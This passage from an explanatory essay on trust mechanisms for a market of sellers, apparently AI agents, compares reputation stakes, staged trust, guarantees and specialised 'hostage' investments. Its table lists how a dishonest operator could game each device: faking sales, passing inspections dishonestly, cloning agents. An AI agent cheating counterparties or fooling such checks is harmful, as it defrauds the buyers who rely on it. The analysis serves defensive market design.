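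A registered name is a better candidate because only one party can control it at a time. Baxi proposes a "reputation stake", in which an agent's audit history is public and the agent loses future contracts if it is visibly demoted. If the archive could have a seller's name struck off after a fair ruling, the archive would gain nothing by doing so, while an established seller might lose more than it could steal.

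The more a name would cost to replace, the more it deters its owner from cheating. If a market charges a 1% fee on sales, an operator can fake $2,000 of sales for $20. Replacing a name with that record would therefore cost the operator only $20, although an honest seller may have worked for months to earn the same record. The two names look identical in the archive, so it can't be used to tell which owner would lose more by giving up the name.

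Williamson thought credible commitments mainly accompanied irreversible, specialised investments, which suggests a hostage that still works when computing is cheap. Suppose a seller spends $30 training a model to read the handwriting of the archive's clerks. The model is useless elsewhere but saves the seller $2 a batch. If the archive lets the seller keep the saving, it earns $3 a batch, and honest dealing is worth 3 / 0.05 = $60, which is more than the $50 advance. A rich operator might train the same model for 30 cents, but it would still lose $60 of future profit by stealing. The hostage binds only a seller that can do the work and expects to stay in business, because one that plans to disappear has no future profit to lose.

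The table sets the four costs side by side.

| Device | What it costs | Who pays | What a rich dishonest operator would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Time, and with a delay function a processor for each name | Every new seller | Prepare many names at once and use them in turn |
| Starting small | Most of the profit from early batches | Every new seller, and the buyer, which gets less work done | Take the first advance from many buyers, or build a record and then steal |
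| Guarantee | An inspection fee and a premium, plus repayment of any claim | The seller, or the guarantor if it can't recover its loss | Learn to pass the inspection, copy the agent and hide behind a company with no assets |
| Hostage | Nothing unless the seller loses it | A seller that cheats, or one wrongly found to have cheated | Post a name that looks valuable but is cheap to replace |
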